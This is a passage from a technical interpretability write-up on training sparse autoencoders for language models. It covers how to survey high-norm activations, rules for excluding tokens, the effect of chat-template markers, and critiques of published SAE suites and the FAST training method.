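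Both papers treat the signal along PC1 as real, and the language models depend on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 coefficient at every token with its overall mean, the next-token loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 nats in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Replacing it with the mean for the same token position barely changed the loss in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so in those two models PC1 gives later layers almost no information about the text beyond the token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss still rose to 4.44, as expected if high-norm tokens also occur at positions that vary from text to text.

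A feature that carries a share of such a signal is hard to describe in terms of text. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature fires, then scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the 100 most important features scored 0.47 to 0.57, and 100 random features scored 0.72 to 0.81. Swapping the two language models' roles narrowed the gap (0.59 to 0.67 against 0.70 to 0.79) but did not close it. In Llama-3.1-8B the most important features scored slightly higher than the random ones, perhaps because "fires on the first token" accurately describes a feature that fires only at BOS. A description can therefore predict a feature's activity well even when the feature's direction depends arbitrarily on the random seed.

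## Finding high-norm positions and deciding which to exclude

The seed-dependent features along PC1 come from a small share of the tokens, so the most direct remedy is to leave those tokens' activations out of the SAE's training data while keeping the tokens in the language model's input. The SAE will then reconstruct those positions poorly if anyone applies it to them later. The researcher also has to know where the tokens are, which depends on the model, the layer and how the text was prepared. Leaving out the first token of each text removes nearly all of PC1's dominance in GPT-2 but hardly any in Qwen-2.5-7B.

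### Surveying the norms before training

A survey of the activations costs little next to SAE training, and it needs only a forward pass of the language model:

1. Prepare a sample in exactly the same way as the training data, with the same tokenizer settings, the same context length and the same joining of documents. Save the activations at the layer of interest, without the padding.
2. Compute the norm of each activation vector and the ratio of the maximum to the median. Count the vectors longer than 5, 10 and 20 times the median.
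3. Group the norms by position, counting from the first real token of each text.
4. Group them by token. For each token that appears among the long vectors, also count how often it has an ordinary norm. A period may be long once per text and ordinary everywhere else.
5. Compute the PC1 share on all tokens. Then apply each candidate exclusion and compute it again, fitting a new PC1 each time.

The sample has to be large enough to contain rare cases. Delisle and Tan used about 10,000 tokens per model when they compared exclusions. If one token in 10,000 has a very long vector, a sample of that size contains about one such token, so 100,000 tokens would be safer.

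The norms and the PC1 share are closely connected. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the tokens all have the same long vector. Suppose also that this vector lies $r$ times as far from the average ordinary vector as ordinary vectors typically do (in root mean square). With the spread of the ordinary vectors as the unit, the gap between the two groups contributes $p(1-p)r^2$ to the variance, all of it along one direction. The spread among ordinary tokens contributes $1-p$. If $w_1$ is PC1's share, dividing the first quantity by the second gives

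$$\frac{w_1}{1-w_1} \approx p\,r^2$$

With one long vector per 100 tokens, PC1 holds 20% of the variance at $r = 5$, 50% at $r = 10$, 80% at $r = 20$ and 99% at $r = 100$. These are estimates, because the formula ignores differences among the long vectors and the ordinary variance along PC1. If the ordinary vectors average out near zero, $r$ is close to the ratio of the long vectors' norm to the ordinary norm. An exclusion rule has to catch nearly all the long vectors, because at $r = 200$, missing one per 10,000 tokens still leaves PC1 with 80% of the variance.

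Delisle and Tan report both quantities for DINOv2-base, a vision transformer that processes image patches instead of text tokens. Its longest patch vector is 57 times as long as the median, and PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance. In a version pretrained with four "registers", extra tokens that can hold the large values in place of the patches, the ratio is 1.7 and the PC1 share is 4%. Adding a register to the original model after training and redirecting the output of two neurons into it lowered the ratio to 18.6 and the PC1 share to 76%. Redirecting 50 neurons lowered them to 2.3 and 4%.

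The survey has to cover the layer the SAE will train on. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. The share stays above 87% through layer 8 and drops to 45% at layer 10. In three copies of the model with random weights, it was about 4 to 5% at every layer, which gives a rough idea of what PC1's share might be without high-norm positions.

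A histogram of the individual activation values can reveal a problem that norms miss. If one coordinate is large at every token, all the norms are similar and their ratio looks normal. Excluding positions does not help then, because every position is affected. OSU NLP Group's *Bird MAE Debugging* describes a case in which a single coordinate disrupted SAE training, and recommends a histogram of the values from 300,000 tokens to find such outliers. The fix in that case was to record the activations after a normalization layer instead of from the raw residual stream.

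### How much each exclusion removes

Delisle and Tan carried out the last step of this survey on six models, with WikiText paragraphs cut off at 128 tokens. They computed the PC1 share on all tokens, then without position zero (the first slot of each sequence), and finally without position zero or any special tokens. For two of the models they also ran the text without the BOS token that the tokenizer normally adds. The figures are percentages of the variance:

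| Model | All tokens | Without position zero | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added BOS | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no added BOS | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

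In GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its BOS token, excluding one position per text solves the problem. The remaining 3 to 4% is no more than the share in the untrained Pythia models.

In the two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, the exclusion had a real effect that is hard to see in percentages close to 100. In Pythia-1.4B, the variance along PC1 fell from 22 to 11 times the variance in all other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it fell from about 770 to about 310 times. The first position therefore accounted for half or more of the excess in both models, but the variance along PC1 was still much larger than the variance in all other directions. Other figures also suggest that Qwen-2.5-7B has high-norm tokens later in the text. High-norm tokens made up 1.9% of its test tokens, compared with 1.4% in GPT-2, where only the first token has massive activations. If the first token accounts for a similar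 share in both models, about a quarter of Qwen's high-norm tokens occur later.

Llama-3.1-8B behaves very differently without the BOS token. Its PC1 share rises slightly, and excluding position zero now leaves it at 91%. Some other token must have a very large vector, as the first period does in Mistral-7B without BOS. Delisle and Tan do not list the tokens responsible, but there need not be many. In the normal run, 128 BOS tokens among 10,015 raise PC1 to 96.6%, which gives an $r$ of about 47. With the same $r$, about 46 long vectors would explain the 91%, or about one for every three texts.

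The last column of the table excludes position zero as well as the special tokens, so it does not show the effect of excluding special tokens alone. In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B, it matches the results of excluding only position zero, so these texts contain no special tokens after the first position. The first token is presumably ordinary text too, since only Llama and Gemma have an extra run without an added BOS. If so, excluding special tokens alone would change nothing in these models, and PC1 would still account for 97% of the variance in GPT-2.

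Delisle and Tan also repeated the comparison with a limit of 512 tokens, and the results hardly changed. This does not show that context length is unimportant, because most WikiText paragraphs are short and the higher limit only raised the average length from 77 to 100 tokens for GPT-2.

### The odd result for Gemma

In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out position zero lowers the PC1 share by only 10 percentage points, and leaving out special tokens lowers it by another 52. The two exclusions should have the same effect, because Gemma-2-2B, like Llama, adds a BOS token by default. Delisle and Tan do not explain the difference.

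The likely reason is padding, which can go before or after a short text. If it goes before, position zero holds padding and the BOS token comes later. Excluding position zero then removes the BOS token only from texts that fill the whole window.

The token counts support this explanation. At the 512-token limit, the run with BOS has 128 more tokens than the run without it, one for each text. At the 128-token limit, it has only 78 more, so the other 50 texts must have filled the window, and adding BOS pushed out their last token. With padding before the text, excluding position zero would remove 50 BOS tokens and keep 78. The formula above predicts that the PC1 share would then fall from 76.5% to 66.6%, and Delisle and Tan measured 66.7%. At the 512-token limit, no text fills the window, so position zero should never hold a real token and excluding it should have no effect. The measured share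 was 70.79% with and without the exclusion.

Delisle and Tan describe adding padding after the text when they prepared their SAE training data, which does not fit this explanation. They may have kept the tokenizer's setting for this comparison, but they do not confirm this in the paper. If the explanation is right, Gemma's high-norm position is the first real token, as in Llama, and they failed to exclude it because they counted positions from the wrong place. Anyone who excludes by position should therefore use the padding mask (the record of which slots hold padding) to find the first real token.

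Unlike in Llama, no other token in Gemma-2-2B takes over the BOS token's role when BOS is missing, and PC1 then holds less than 9% of the variance with no positions excluded. Running Gemma without BOS could therefore avoid the problem, but removing a token from the model's input is a much larger intervention than removing its activation from the SAE's data, since every later token can attend to it. A LessWrong post, *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, describes an example of the risk, observed by Xiao and others. In streaming applications, which discard old tokens to save memory, performance collapsed once the first several positions were gone, because the model was using them as attention sinks. An SAE trained on text without BOS might also learn from activations that the model rarely produces in normal use.

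### Excluding by position, by token or by norm

A rule that excludes by position removes the first token, whatever it is. This suits GPT-2, where an ordinary word can occupy the first position, and training pipelines that cut joined documents into chunks beginning mid-sentence. The rule misses any high-norm positions later in the text. It can also discard ordinary tokens for no benefit, as it would in Gemma-2-2B without BOS.

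Another experiment by Delisle and Tan, on Pythia-160M, suggests what the rule misses. They used text cut into full chunks. Leaving out the first position lowered the PC1 share from 88% to 80% with 128-token chunks, and from 67% to 55% with 512-token chunks. If the remaining high-norm tokens were, for example, all the periods, they would be equally frequent in short and long chunks, and the remaining PC1 share would not depend on chunk length. But with the first position left out, the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest fell from 4.0 to 1.2 as the chunks became four times longer, which is roughly what would happen if each chunk had a fixed number of high-norm tokens after the first position. LLaMA2-7B has this pattern, with massive activations only at the first token and at the first period or newline. Pythia-160M may be similar, but nobody has listed its high-norm tokens in these experiments.

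Filtering by token identity removes chosen tokens wherever they occur. It works well for BOS, including a BOS token in the middle of a context, and it still works when texts are padded. It does nothing for models whose texts begin with an ordinary token. It also works badly for delimiters that have a large norm only once per text. If one token in 25 is a period, dropping all periods discards 4% of the data to remove a single high-norm position from each text.

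Excluding every special token can also remove positions with ordinary norms. In Gemma-2-2B without BOS, excluding special tokens changed the PC1 share from 8.69% to 8.72%, so the text must contain a special token other than BOS, probably the placeholder that WikiText uses for rare words. This token evidently has no unusual norm, but the rule still excludes it.

A norm filter drops any activation whose norm exceeds a chosen multiple of the median norm, so it needs no assumption about where high-norm activations occur. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between the norm and the PC1 coefficient, both at the first position and at later ones, which makes the norm a nearly perfect substitute for the coefficient. A norm filter also works for vision models, where high-norm patches have no fixed position or token identity.

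Choosing the multiple is easy when the norms leave a wide gap. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models after filtering out activations with "extremely large" norms, but did not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried three cutoffs on activations from Qwen3-8B:

| Layer | PC1 share, all tokens | Cutoff at 5× the median | Cutoff at 10× | Cutoff at 20× |
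|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 99.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 75.0% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 74.9% |

At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs remove the same 0.8% of tokens, so few if any tokens have norms between 5 and 20 times the median. This fraction is close to one token per 128-token context (0.78%), which is consistent with what *Qwen-Scope* reports, that outliers in this model occur especially at the first token.

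The cutoff of 20 removes almost nothing at layer 30. Applying the formula to the PC1 shares gives an $r$ of about 200 at layer 7, 115 at layer 18 and 19 at layer 30, just below the cutoff. The long vectors probably keep a similar length through most of the network while the ordinary ones grow. A cutoff chosen at an early layer can therefore fail at a later one, so the survey has to include the distribution of norms at each layer. Where the distribution has no gap, any cutoff will either keep some outliers or discard tokens that are only moderately unusual.

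The filter's effect also depends on whether it measures the norm before or after subtracting the mean. For some of their SAE training runs, Delisle and Tan used a cutoff of ten times the median norm of the centered activations. If one token in 100 has a vector 100 times longer than the others, the mean shifts by about the length of an ordinary vector. Subtracting the mean then lengthens ordinary vectors by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ if the shift is perpendicular to them. The median rises by the same factor, so a cutoff of 10 times the centered median acts like a cutoff of about 14 times the raw median. The difference is harmless when the gap between ordinary and high-norm vectors is wide, but not in a case like layer 30.

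The filter also removes different tokens at different layers, and none at layers before the spike appears, so SAEs trained on several layers of one model would learn from slightly different data. To compare them, a researcher could run the filter at the layer with the clearest gap and exclude those same positions at every layer.

### Packing several documents into one context

Packing several documents into one long context changes which rule works. It makes first positions rarer, which lowers PC1's share of the variance by about as much as the formula predicts. In Pythia-160M, the ratio of PC1's variance to the rest falls from 2.0 in chunks of 512 tokens to almost exactly a quarter of that, 0.49, in packed contexts of 2,049 tokens.

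Separators between documents are another candidate for exclusion. Delisle and Tan joined documents with EOS tokens and computed the PC1 share with and without them. Only 22 of 100,000 activations came from EOS tokens, and excluding them lowered the share from 33.0% to 31.6%. So a few of the separators probably have large norms, but they account for little of the PC1 share in this model.

BOS tokens at document boundaries would matter more in a model such as Mistral-7B, which gives BOS a massive activation even in the middle of a text. A rule based on position in the context would catch the first BOS and miss the others. It may also miss high-norm tokens if the attention mask prevents tokens from attending to earlier documents, because the first token of each document can then attend only to itself and should develop the same spike as the first token of the context. For packed data, the survey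 should therefore record each token's distance from the start of its document as well as its position in the context.

### What published SAE suites leave out

Most published suites exclude tokens by identity. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2, excluding activations from BOS, EOS and padding tokens. Its successor for Gemma 3, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes only what changed in the training method and mentions no change to this rule. Delisle and Tan list it among the suites that exclude start, end and padding tokens, along with Llama Scope, a suite for Llama-3.1-8B.

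Delisle and Tan scored these suites on WikiText with the usual FVU and with an FVU that ignores PC1. The two scores together reveal how dominant PC1 still is after the exclusion. If ignoring PC1 raises the unexplained fraction by a factor $R$, PC1 must hold at least $1 - 1/R$ of the variance. The table applies this to a middle layer of each model, except for the last two rows, where Delisle and Tan measured the share directly:

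| Suite | Left out of training | Who describes the rule | PC1 share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | BOS, EOS, padding | Lieberum and colleagues | At least 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 36% in Gemma-2-9B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | The same tokens | McDougall and colleagues, by reference to Gemma Scope | At least 55% in Gemma-3-1B |
| Llama Scope | Start, end, padding | Delisle and Tan | At least 2% |
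| Qwen-Scope | Extremely long vectors, cutoff not stated | *Qwen-Scope* | 2.5% in Qwen3-8B, with the trial cutoffs |
| SAEs from the tiling experiments | Padding only | Delisle and Tan | 70 to 99.9% |

Excluding positions by token identity works for Llama-3.1-8B, as the earlier comparison would predict. It works less well for the larger Gemma 2 model, and in Gemma-3-1B more than half of the variance still lies along one direction after all start and end tokens are removed. One cannot tell from these scores whether that variance comes from a few overlooked high-norm tokens or from ordinary tokens being spread out along one direction. In the second case, excluding positions would not remove it. Measuring norms by token would settle the question, so the survey is worth running even when one copies the settings of an established suite.

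An exclusion rule that suits one model may be unnecessary for another in the same family. *Qwen-Scope* reports that extreme norms appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, two of the seven models in that release. The paper says the filter was meant to stabilize the reconstruction objective, but it does not compare SAEs trained with and without the filter.

Anyone who trains with an existing code library should check which tokens it adds and which activations it drops before adding their own exclusion rule. The survey will be misleading if the library adds a BOS token that the survey left out, or drops activations that the survey counted. The published description of an SAE should include the exclusion rule, with the exact cutoff of any norm filter, so that later users can tell which positions the SAE was not meant to reconstruct. For chat models, the rule should also specify whether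 to exclude the tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, since a rule limited to BOS, EOS and padding does not cover them.

### Short prefixes and repeated examples

Activations at early positions also repeat far more often than those at later ones, regardless of their norms. An activation depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. If every text starts with BOS, the activation at BOS is always the same. The next position has at most $|T|$ different activations, where $|T|$ is the vocabulary size, and the one after that has at most $|T|^2$. Each training text supplies one example per position, so positions with fewer possible activations have more repeats. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) argue that this imbalance pushes SAEs toward memorizing common short prefixes.

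Dooms and Wilhelm trained SAEs on GPT-2 using about 300 million tokens in contexts of 256, or about 1.2 million contexts. If each context begins with BOS, the data contain 1.2 million copies of a single vector. The next position adds another 1.2 million vectors, but GPT-2's vocabulary limits them to about 50,000 distinct ones. A word that makes up 4% of all text would produce about 47,000 identical vectors there. A hundred tokens later, hardly any prefix occurs twice. They also found that in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length.

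To look for signs of memorization, they fed single tokens after BOS to a published set of GPT-2 SAEs. Reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens at all three layers they tested (5, 8 and 11). Common prefixes also activated fewer features. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens. They estimated that 35 to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. At layer 8, 24% of the features did not activate on any single token, and a minority did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. These features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

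This evidence does not show that the early positions are responsible. A feature that responds to "the" after BOS will probably also respond to "the" in the middle of a text, and common words are common at every position. Dooms and Wilhelm found that activations deep in a text are very similar to the activations of isolated tokens, often including that of the last token read. Their SAEs could therefore have learned token features from positions throughout the text. A cleaner test would be to train one SAE with the first several positions and one without them, and compare how many token features each learns.

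Instead of excluding positions, Dooms and Wilhelm changed the SAE. They added a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the vector for the current token $t$ to its output:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec} f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of feature activations. Each lookup vector starts as the activation of its token directly after BOS, or a scaled-down version of it. The table supplies what can be predicted from the token alone, which leaves the features free to represent context. On layer 8 of GPT-2, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features, and reached their final scores 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, the table reduced the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE, relative to the original loss, from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at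 layer 20. The Pythia SAEs were all undertrained, however, with only 70 million tokens each.

The lookup table gives the SAE a separate vector for BOS, which could absorb a constant massive activation in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. It would not help much in GPT-2 when ordinary words occupy the first position, because a word has the same lookup vector there as everywhere else. Excluding the first several positions removes both the high-norm first token and the most repetitive prefixes, but the share of data lost depends on the length of the texts. Dropping five positions removes 0.5% of the data from contexts of 1,024 tokens, but 6.5% from WikiText paragraphs that average 77 tokens.

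## Chat-template markers: structural tokens that carry information

An SAE loses almost nothing when BOS tokens are excluded from its training data, because the activation there is the same in every text. The activations of chat-template markers can vary, even though the same few tokens recur in every conversation, because a marker that follows a message can attend to it. Some markers may therefore hold information about the user's request or the coming reply, and excluding every special token would keep that information out of the dictionary.

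### A short conversation, token by token

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give a minimal example from Gemma 2, in which the user writes "Hi" and the model answers "Hello". The full text has 13 tokens, and 11 of them belong to the template:

| Position | Token | What comes before it | Can the activation vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
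| 1 | BOS | Nothing | No |
| 2–4 | Turn-start marker, "user", newline | Template only | No |
| 5 | "Hi" | Template only | Yes |
| 6–7 | Turn-end marker, newline | The request | Yes |
| 8–10 | Turn-start marker, "model", newline | The request | Yes |
| 11 | "Hello" | The request | Yes |
| 12–13 | Turn-end marker, newline | The request and the reply | Yes |

The last column follows from the causal mask. The first four tokens have the same predecessors in every conversation, so their activations never change. The template tokens from position 6 onward are also the same in every conversation, but they can attend to the request. The activation at position 10 has to depend on the request, at least in the last layers, because the model uses it to predict the first word of its reply.

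A rule that drops special tokens would remove BOS and the turn markers from this template but keep "user", "model" and the newlines, which are ordinary vocabulary. It would therefore drop positions 1, 2, 6, 8 and 12 and keep position 10. The activations at positions 1 and 2 are constant, but those at positions 6, 8 and 12 can carry information about the conversation.

### Which markers have long vectors

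No published study seems to have measured the norms of individual markers. Indirect evidence comes from Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, who trained SAEs on seven Llama and Qwen chat models. For each marker, they list the features with the highest activations, averaged over 1,000 conversations. Because the feature directions have unit length, a feature's activation equals the length of the vector that it adds to the reconstruction. The table gives the strongest feature for each token, in the SAEs trained with their own method:

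| Model | Turn start | "user" | "assistant" | Turn end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 | 37.2 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 248.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 425.7 | 462.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The turn-start marker scores unusually high in every model, and "user" does in two of the Qwen models. Nothing suggests that the turn-end marker or "assistant" has an unusually long vector. In Qwen2.5, the turn-start marker probably scores high because of its position. These models have no BOS token, so a templated conversation begins with the turn-start marker, which then becomes the attention sink. The figures are averages of maximum activations, so a marker could score high even if only its first occurrence has a long vector.

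The strong feature probably has little to do with conversations. Li and colleagues also trained SAEs on ordinary pretraining text, which should contain hardly any markers. One such SAE, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, still had a feature that activated at 288 on the turn-start marker and 312 on "user". It presumably learned this feature from the first tokens of ordinary text, which reach the same high-norm state.

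In Llama, the turn-start marker comes second, after BOS, so its position does not explain its high values as easily. Only measuring the norms directly could show whether it is also a sink.

### What the markers encode

Minder and colleagues looked for differences between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version with a crosscoder, an SAE that reads the activations of two models together. It computes one list of feature activations $f_j$ but has a separate decoder direction for each model, $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{chat}$. The relative lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses a feature:

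$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{chat}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)}\right)$$

A feature scores 0.5 if its directions in the base and chat models are equally long, and 1 if it has no direction in the base model. Minder and colleagues call features that score above 0.9 "chat-only". An L1 penalty can push a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model has the feature, so they relied on a BatchTopK crosscoder, in which their checks found few such errors. They trained it on layer 13 activations from a mix of web text and conversations. Of its chat-only features, 40% fired mainly on template tokens.

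To test whether the chat model depends on these positions, they then replaced its layer-13 activations with those of the base model, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, which is zero when the two are identical. When they kept the chat model's activations at the template tokens and replaced only the rest, the divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the second to tenth response tokens. They left out the first response token because its prediction comes directly from a template position.

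For comparison, they ranked features by $\Delta_j$, took the upper half of the top 3,176, and added them to the base activations at every position. This removed about half of the divergence in the early tokens. Keeping the chat activations only at the template tokens removed as much or slightly more.

This result shows that the template positions matter, but there are two possible reasons. The markers may hold information about the request, or the base model, which has seen few templated conversations, may produce poor activations at the markers that restoring the chat activations repairs. Swapping the marker activations between two conversations with different requests would distinguish these explanations. Minder and colleagues cite evidence for the first explanation from Leong and others (2025), who found that refusals of harmful requests relied on information gathered at the template tokens.

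*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested how removing parts of the template affects the safety of models trained to imitate another model's chat responses, using HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. These models remained less safe than the corresponding base models under several reduced templates, especially without BOS and end-of-turn tokens. The effect of removing the role names varied between models, and no single part of the template explained the loss of safety. So a marker's importance probably has to be established for each model.

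### FAST: training on separate conversations

Li and colleagues object to training chat-model SAEs on blocks cut from joined texts, because tokens in a conversation can attend to unrelated text earlier in the block, which changes their activations. Their alternative, Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST), formats each conversation with the chat template and runs the language model on it separately. The activations go into a buffer of 262,144 vectors. The training code shuffles the buffer, passes half of it to the SAE and refills it. The SAE therefore still receives activations in random order, and only the language model's context differs.

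The experiment compared FAST with two baselines. One used 2,048-token blocks of pretraining text from the Pile, and the other used blocks of the same length cut from the FAST conversations. All three methods used 40.96 million training tokens. The conversations came from five public datasets, which held 4.76 million conversations after deduplication. The test set was 5,000 other conversations.

The results are base-2 logarithms of the mean squared error. Converted back to plain errors, three of the SAEs with an L1 penalty compare as follows:

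| Model and layer | Test tokens | Pretraining blocks | Conversation blocks | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 | All | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| | Special | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 | All | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| | Special | 36.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 14 | All | 1.33 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| | Special | 11.7 | 7.8 | 0.42 |

The headline number in *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is 0.6468, from the Qwen2.5-7B row. It is the logarithm of one SAE's reconstruction error at special tokens only, which here include the role names. The first version of the study mislabeled it as a mean squared error in token reconstruction.

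The first column shows what can happen when an SAE's training data doesn't include the markers. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on pretraining text instead of conversation blocks raised the overall error by 12% but more than doubled the error at special tokens. The SAE had no examples for learning directions that matter only at those tokens. All these SAEs take the chat model's activations as input. An SAE trained on the base model would lack the same examples, and it would also have to reconstruct activations that chat training had changed.

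FAST had the lowest special-token error in 77 of the 80 combinations of model, layer, dictionary width and SAE type, and the lowest overall error in 65. Context length explains little of this advantage. With conversations cut off at 2,048 tokens, FAST's special-token error at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B was still about a sixth of the conversation-block SAE's.

The share of the improvement that comes from feeding conversations separately varies a lot between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching to conversation data lowered the special-token error 13-fold, and separate feeding then lowered the remaining error by less than half. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, separate feeding lowered it 18-fold. High-norm first positions may explain this. Under FAST, every conversation begins at the first position, so the turn-start marker is often a sink in the SAE's training data. In a block, the marker usually comes later and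 may have an ordinary vector. If Li and colleagues also ran each test conversation separately, the test contained many sinks of a kind that was rare in the training data of block-trained SAEs. Reporting the error without the first few positions would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to cleaner gradients. They measured the gradient signal-to-noise ratio,

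$$\mathrm{GSNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}$$

where $g$ is the gradient from one training batch. They argue that unrelated context adds variance to the gradient without changing its mean, which lowers the ratio. At the start of training on Llama-3.1-8B, the GSNR was 0.50 with FAST and 0.24 to 0.26 with the baselines. To isolate the effect of context, they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation, and the ratio fell to 0.28.

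The prefix also changes how often first positions occur, which alone could lower the GSNR. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the tokens have nearly the same very long vector and supply almost the whole gradient. The mean gradient is then proportional to $p$, and its variance over batches of $B$ tokens is proportional to $p(1-p)/B$. This gives a GSNR of about $Bp$. Adding 512 tokens to each sequence reduces $p$ by making first positions rarer. Repeating the experiment without high-norm positions could distinguish the two causes.

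The comparison also does not control for sparsity. Li and colleagues fixed the weight of the sparsity penalty, but the number of active features can still differ between SAEs, and an SAE that uses more features can reconstruct better. Some differences between their JumpReLU SAEs are so large that sparsity seems a plausible cause. For example, at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the special-token error was millions of times smaller with FAST than with conversation blocks.

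A low squared error at the markers does not guarantee that the model behaves normally there. FAST had the lowest KL divergence at special tokens in 11 of 12 JumpReLU comparisons. The exception was layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, where FAST's divergence was 51 times that of the conversation-block SAE, although its squared error at special tokens was 36 times lower. The KL values are best read as relative. In Qwen2.5-3B, the SAEs trained on pretraining blocks raised the next-token loss by 46 to 51% but had an overall divergence of only 0.006, which is hard to reconcile unless Li and colleagues scaled the divergence in some way.

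FAST also produced more features that GPT-4o judged interpretable. GPT-4o scored the consistency of the five texts that activated each feature most, from 1 to 5. In Llama-3.2-3B, 21.1% of the FAST features scored 4 or 5, compared with 7.0% for pretraining blocks and 10.2% for conversation blocks. These scores cover the whole dictionary, so they do not show whether the features at the markers became clearer.

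### Steering with marker features

Li and colleagues also report that amplifying marker features improves the model's answers. They used 1,000 conversations to find the feature with the highest activation at each marker. They added this feature's direction, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 200, while the model answered ten other questions. They describe the effect as an inverted U, in which moderate values made answers more relevant and engaging, while values above 100 led to repetition.

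The evidence for this is the answers to three of the ten questions, with the researchers' own comments. They describe no scoring scale, no blind raters and no comparison with another feature or a random direction. They also used the same answers to identify the useful range of $\alpha$ and to judge quality, and that range differed between questions and models. When asked how a hammer differs from a magnet, Qwen2.5-7B gave a correct short answer without steering. At $\alpha = 100$ it drew the same distinction at greater length, with numbered points. When asked about a person's profession, it already invented facts at that setting.

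The experiment therefore shows that adding this direction changes the style of some answers, but not that it improves answers in general. It also does not support the researchers' suggestion that the features encode "meta-cognitive" aspects of reasoning. In both models, the steered feature is the one with the unusually high activation at the turn-start marker, and in Qwen2.5-7B it is probably an attention-sink feature.

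### Markers in released chat-model SAEs

Google has released SAEs for every layer of both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3, at five model sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to its *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the SAEs for the smallest chat model as fine-tuned on that model, which suggests that they began as SAEs for the pretrained one. If training still excludes only BOS, EOS and padding tokens, as the account by McDougall and colleagues implies, then the training data includes the turn markers in the fine-tuning text.

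Li and colleagues released 240 SAEs, which matches their 80 combinations times three training methods, so two thirds are probably the baselines. Researchers studying markers need to know which method produced a given file, because the SAEs trained on pretraining blocks often reconstruct markers much worse.

### A procedure for chat models

Since the same marker may be a sink at the start of a conversation and carry information later, the decision should depend on each occurrence rather than on the token alone:

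1. Run a few thousand conversations through the exact template, including any system prompt, and record the norm at every template token. Keep the first turn-start marker separate from later ones, and include the role names and newlines.
2. Compare these norms with the median for message tokens at the same layer. Exclude only the occurrences that are sinks, which a norm filter can do if there is a clear gap. Keep all other markers, even if the tokenizer classes them as special.
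3. Before excluding a high-norm marker, remove PC1 and measure how much its activation still varies between conversations. If it varies about as much as a message token does, keep it and deal with its length when scaling the data.
4. After training, report the reconstruction error for each kept marker next to the error for message tokens. Also report how much the model's predictions change at the markers when it runs on the reconstruction.

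The fourth step also applies to an SAE that someone else trained on a base model or on text without markers. If its error is several times as large on the markers as on message tokens, fine-tuning it on templated conversations is safer than interpreting the features that fire on the markers.

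## Normalizing activations when the data contain outliers

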